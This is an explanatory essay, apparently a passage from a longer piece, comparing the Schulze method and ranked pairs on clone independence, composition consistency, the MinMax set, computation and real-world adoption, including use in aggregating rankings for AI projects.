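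A defender of the Schulze method could reply that b's results contain information about the other candidates. Since d beats b by 17 and b beats a by 5, perhaps we should think better of d and worse of a, and it would be reasonable to change our minds when we lose that information. But a method can use all the evidence without violating LIIA. The Kemeny rule, which has the best claim to treat votes as evidence, satisfies it. A Kemeny ranking has the smallest possible total disagreement with the voters' pairwise preferences. If reordering a run of consecutive candidates reduced the disagreement over those candidates, the same change would reduce the total for the full ranking, which is impossible because that total is already the smallest.

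### Why clones do not change the winner

The Kemeny rule is vulnerable to clones, while ranked pairs and the Schulze method protect against them. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, while Zimmerman and Dunne received 182,442 between them. Voters marked only one name, so we can't tell whether they saw the two men as clones, but the result shows how similar candidates can split a majority.

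*Independence of clones* has two parts. Removing one of a group of clones must not change whether any alternative outside the group wins, and it must not change whether the group contains a winner. Berker and colleagues use this election with 15 voters, in which a and a′ are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a > a′ > b > c |
| 5 | c > a′ > a > b |
| 2 | b > c > a > a′ |
| 2 | b > c > a′ > a |

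The clones a and a′ both beat b by 7, b beats c by 5, and c beats both clones by 3. a beats a′ by 1. If a′ is not running, the weakest victory in the cycle is c→a, so both methods give a > b > c. If a′ is running, ranked pairs accepts both clones' victories over b, then accepts b→c, rejects c's victories over the clones, and finally accepts a→a′, which gives a > a′ > b > c. The Schulze method also ranks both clones above b and c.

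The Schulze method is independent of clones because every clone has the same margin against each outsider. Suppose the strongest path between two outsiders enters the group of clones at one clone and leaves it at another. We can skip everything in between by going straight to the second clone, because the link into it is just as strong. Adding a clone therefore can't create a stronger path between two outsiders. Similarly, if one clone has a path to or from an outsider, every other clone has one at least as strong. So the clones rank all above, all below or all level with any given outsider.

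For ranked pairs, clones always create equal margins, such as the two victories over b, so tie-breaking matters. Zavist and Tideman showed that these ties can make the neutral version fail independence of clones, but that breaking them by one voter's ballot makes the method fully independent.

Exact clones are rare in large elections because a single voter can separate them. Berker and colleagues concede that exact clones are unlikely in political elections. They are more plausible when people vote on texts, because anyone can submit a slightly edited copy of an existing draft.

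### Which clone should win

Independence of clones allows any member of a winning group to win, even if most voters prefer another member. In the 15-voter election, more voters prefer a to a′, but the basic Schulze method elects both. The paths a→b→c→a′ and a′→b→c→a both have strength 3. They are stronger than the direct link a→a′, so the preference between the two clones does not affect the result.

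*Composition consistency* prevents this. It requires a rule to pick the same winners whether it considers all the alternatives at once or works in two steps. In the two-step version, the alternatives are divided into groups of clones. The rule first picks the winning groups, treating each group as a single candidate, and then picks the winners within each of those groups. Gilbert Laffond and colleagues introduced this condition in 1996, and Berker and colleagues prove that it is strictly stronger than independence of clones.

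In the example, the group containing a and a′ wins the first stage, and a wins the second by 8–7. Since the basic Schulze method elects a′ as well, it violates composition consistency. For ranked pairs, the answer depends on how the method breaks ties:

| Version | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent | Treats voters equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs, all tie-breaks | no | no | yes |
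| Ranked pairs, ties broken by one fixed voter | yes | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs, each voter's tie-break in turn | yes | no | yes |
| Schulze method, basic version | yes | no | yes |

The third version applies each voter's tie-break separately and elects every candidate who wins at least once. It fails even with two voters, one ranking a > b > c and the other c > b > a. In that case it elects a and c. But if a and b are treated as a group of clones, the group ties with c, and a ties with b inside the group, so the two-stage procedure elects all three.

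Berker and colleagues extend composition consistency to complete rankings. The extended condition requires clones to stay together in the ranking. If several rankings tie, every possible order of the groups must also combine with every possible order inside them. The results in the table carry over to rankings, but Berker and colleagues prove that no ranking rule that treats all voters equally can satisfy the extended condition.

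The same two ballots show why. With one vote on each side, a rule that treats voters and alternatives equally must allow both orders of any pair. If a and b are grouped as clones, the possible results include b > a > c. But b and c are also clones, and grouping them rules out any result that puts a between them, so the two requirements contradict each other.

Schulze agrees that his basic method is not composition-consistent, but he claims that the completed version is. That version orders equal links by first comparing the clones on their own. In the 15-voter election, it treats c→a′ as stronger than c→a because a beats a′. This makes the path from a to a′ stronger than the path back, so a wins alone.

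His claim does not contradict the impossibility result, because he uses a weaker condition. His procedure settles some ties by drawing voters at random, so its result is a lottery over rankings. He requires clones to have the same chance of finishing in each order as they would if no one else ran. Each group of clones must also keep the same chances against outsiders. But the order within a group may depend on whether the group wins.

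Suppose we settle the two-voter election by adopting one voter's ballot at random. The group of a and b then beats c half the time, and b beats a half the time, so the lottery meets Schulze's condition. But b never wins, because b beats a only when c beats both. If the two stages were independent, b would win a quarter of the time. Berker and colleagues point out that ranked pairs fails the stronger condition on these two ballots when a randomly drawn voter breaks the ties.

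Schulze's weaker condition seems sufficient for most organisations, because it lets voters decide which clone does best. But he only outlines his proof, while Berker and colleagues prove in full that ranked pairs with a fixed voter satisfies the stronger condition. The fixed voter has extra influence only when margins are equal, but some groups will object to giving anyone that role.

Berker and colleagues also describe a repair that works for any neutral rule. It arranges the clones in a tree of nested groups, applies the rule to the largest groups first, then repeats this within each winning group. The repaired rule keeps several properties of the original, including equal treatment of voters and the guarantee that the winner belongs to the Smith set.

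With the repair, one changed ballot can break up a group of clones and so change the steps of the procedure. As a result, moving a winner higher on a ballot can make that winner lose, and removing an alternative outside the Smith set can change the result. The original guarantees against these problems now hold only for changes that leave the groups of clones intact.

### What clone independence means for candidates

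These conditions also affect who chooses to run. Berker and colleagues assume that candidates most want to win and otherwise prefer a winner who is close to them. They measure closeness by the size of the smallest group of clones that contains both candidates. Under these assumptions, if a rule is independent of clones and always elects one winner, a candidate never does worse by running than by staying out, whatever the others do.

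Candidates may not trust this result, since checking it requires working out the outcome of every combination of withdrawals. Composition consistency makes the advantage of running easier to see, because organizers can first determine which group wins and only then ask its members whether they want to run. The best result a member could then get by staying out is no better than the worst they could get by running.

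This could make party primaries unnecessary, because the same ballots would choose both the party and its candidate. But the argument depends on every voter ranking the party's candidates together. A party whose supporters disagree about its candidates might still prefer a primary.

### The MinMax set and the case for Schulze's winner

Schulze's case for his method starts from the idea that a good rule for electing one winner should overrule as few voters as possible. Minimax applies this idea to individual alternatives, and the *MinMax set* applies it to groups of alternatives. The MinMax set contains every member of the groups whose worst defeat by an outside alternative is as small as possible, counting only groups that leave out at least one alternative.

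In the 21-voter election, only d on its own has the smallest value, 3, so the set contains the Schulze winner, d, but not the ranked pairs winner, a.

The Schulze method always chooses from the MinMax set. Let β be the smallest worst outside defeat of any group, and let B be a group that achieves it. As shown earlier, P[x,y] equals the smallest worst outside defeat of any group that contains y but not x. So P[x,y] is never below β, and it equals β when x is outside B and y is in B. An alternative outside B therefore can't rank above any member of B. A unique winner ranks above every other alternative, so it must belong to B.

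This is an advantage when the aim is to elect a winner who provokes as little opposition as possible. The difference can be small, though. Electing d overrules the 12 voters who prefer c, while electing a overrules the 13 who prefer b. The advantage also applies only to the choice of winner. Ranked pairs does better on the whole ranking, because its order overrules smaller majorities.

The Schulze method also has an advantage in speed, which is clearest when a group needs only the winner. The basic method takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of alternatives, and divides easily among many processors. Completing the ranking can take much longer, because Schulze's upper limit on the time for resolving ties grows with n⁶, although only an election with a great many ties would come near it. Ranked pairs with a fixed tie-break has about n²/2 links to consider, and checking each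 one for a cycle takes at most about n² steps, so even a simple program needs time proportional to n⁴ at most.

### Following the count by hand

The case for ranked pairs rests on the simple principle that a large majority should outweigh a smaller one that conflicts with it. According to Electowiki, which cites Munger's article, some authors also find the method more intuitive than Schulze's. With four candidates, a person can apply ranked pairs by hand, sorting six margins and making six decisions. The Schulze method requires finding twelve path strengths, each of which may involve comparing several routes.

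Ranked pairs also makes it easy to test one proposed ranking against another. Anyone with the official table of margins can compare the two rankings' lists of overruled margins, as described earlier, without doing any addition.

Under the Schulze method, we can also check a single comparison by hand, using a path and a division of the alternatives into two groups. But somebody has to find the path and the division first, and a complete ranking may need a different path and division for each comparison. If public confidence depends on voters being able to follow the count, ranked pairs has the advantage. This advantage rarely matters in large political elections, because they nearly always have a Condorcet winner.

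### Where organisations use the methods

The Schulze method is used far more widely than Ranked Pairs. Debian adopted it in 2003 and the Gentoo Foundation in 2005, and the Wikimedia Foundation used it to elect trustees in 2008, 2009 and 2011. Schulze also lists several Pirate parties, Italy's Five Star Movement, Spain's Podemos and the Spanish city of Silla, which adopted the method for referendums in 2016. By his count, the organisations using it together have more than four million members, and it is more widespread than all other Condorcet methods combined.

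The membership figure does not show how many people have voted with the Schulze method. Many of the Swedish associations on Schulze's list, for example, use it through a shared decision tool called VoteIT, and he counts all their members. Popularity is also weak evidence of quality, since an organisation may choose a method because suitable software is available or because similar organisations already use it.

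An organisation's rules may require a supermajority to replace the status quo. Schulze recommends considering only the proposals that beat the status quo by the required majority and also rank above it. The highest of these in the completed order wins, and if there are none, the status quo stays. Each new status quo ranks higher than the last in the same transitive order, so repeating the procedure with the same ballots can't lead back to an earlier one.

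Suppose b is the status quo in the 21-voter election, and a proposal needs more than twice as many votes as b to replace it. Candidates c and d qualify, beating b by 15–6 and 19–2, but a does not, because it loses to b. Schulze's procedure selects d, who ranks above c in the Schulze order. If we apply the same procedure to the ranked pairs order, it selects c, whom a majority prefers to d. The choice of method can therefore matter even when the top-ranked candidate is not eligible.

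Both methods have also been used in AI projects. In 2023 OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training chatbots, used ranked pairs to merge several people's rankings of the same replies. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the Habermas Machine, a system they built at Google DeepMind to help groups find common ground. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and applied the Schulze method to the predicted rankings to choose one.

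Clones are a practical concern in work of this kind because a language model can easily produce many nearly identical texts. Berker and colleagues argue that independence of clones and composition consistency therefore matter more here than in political elections.
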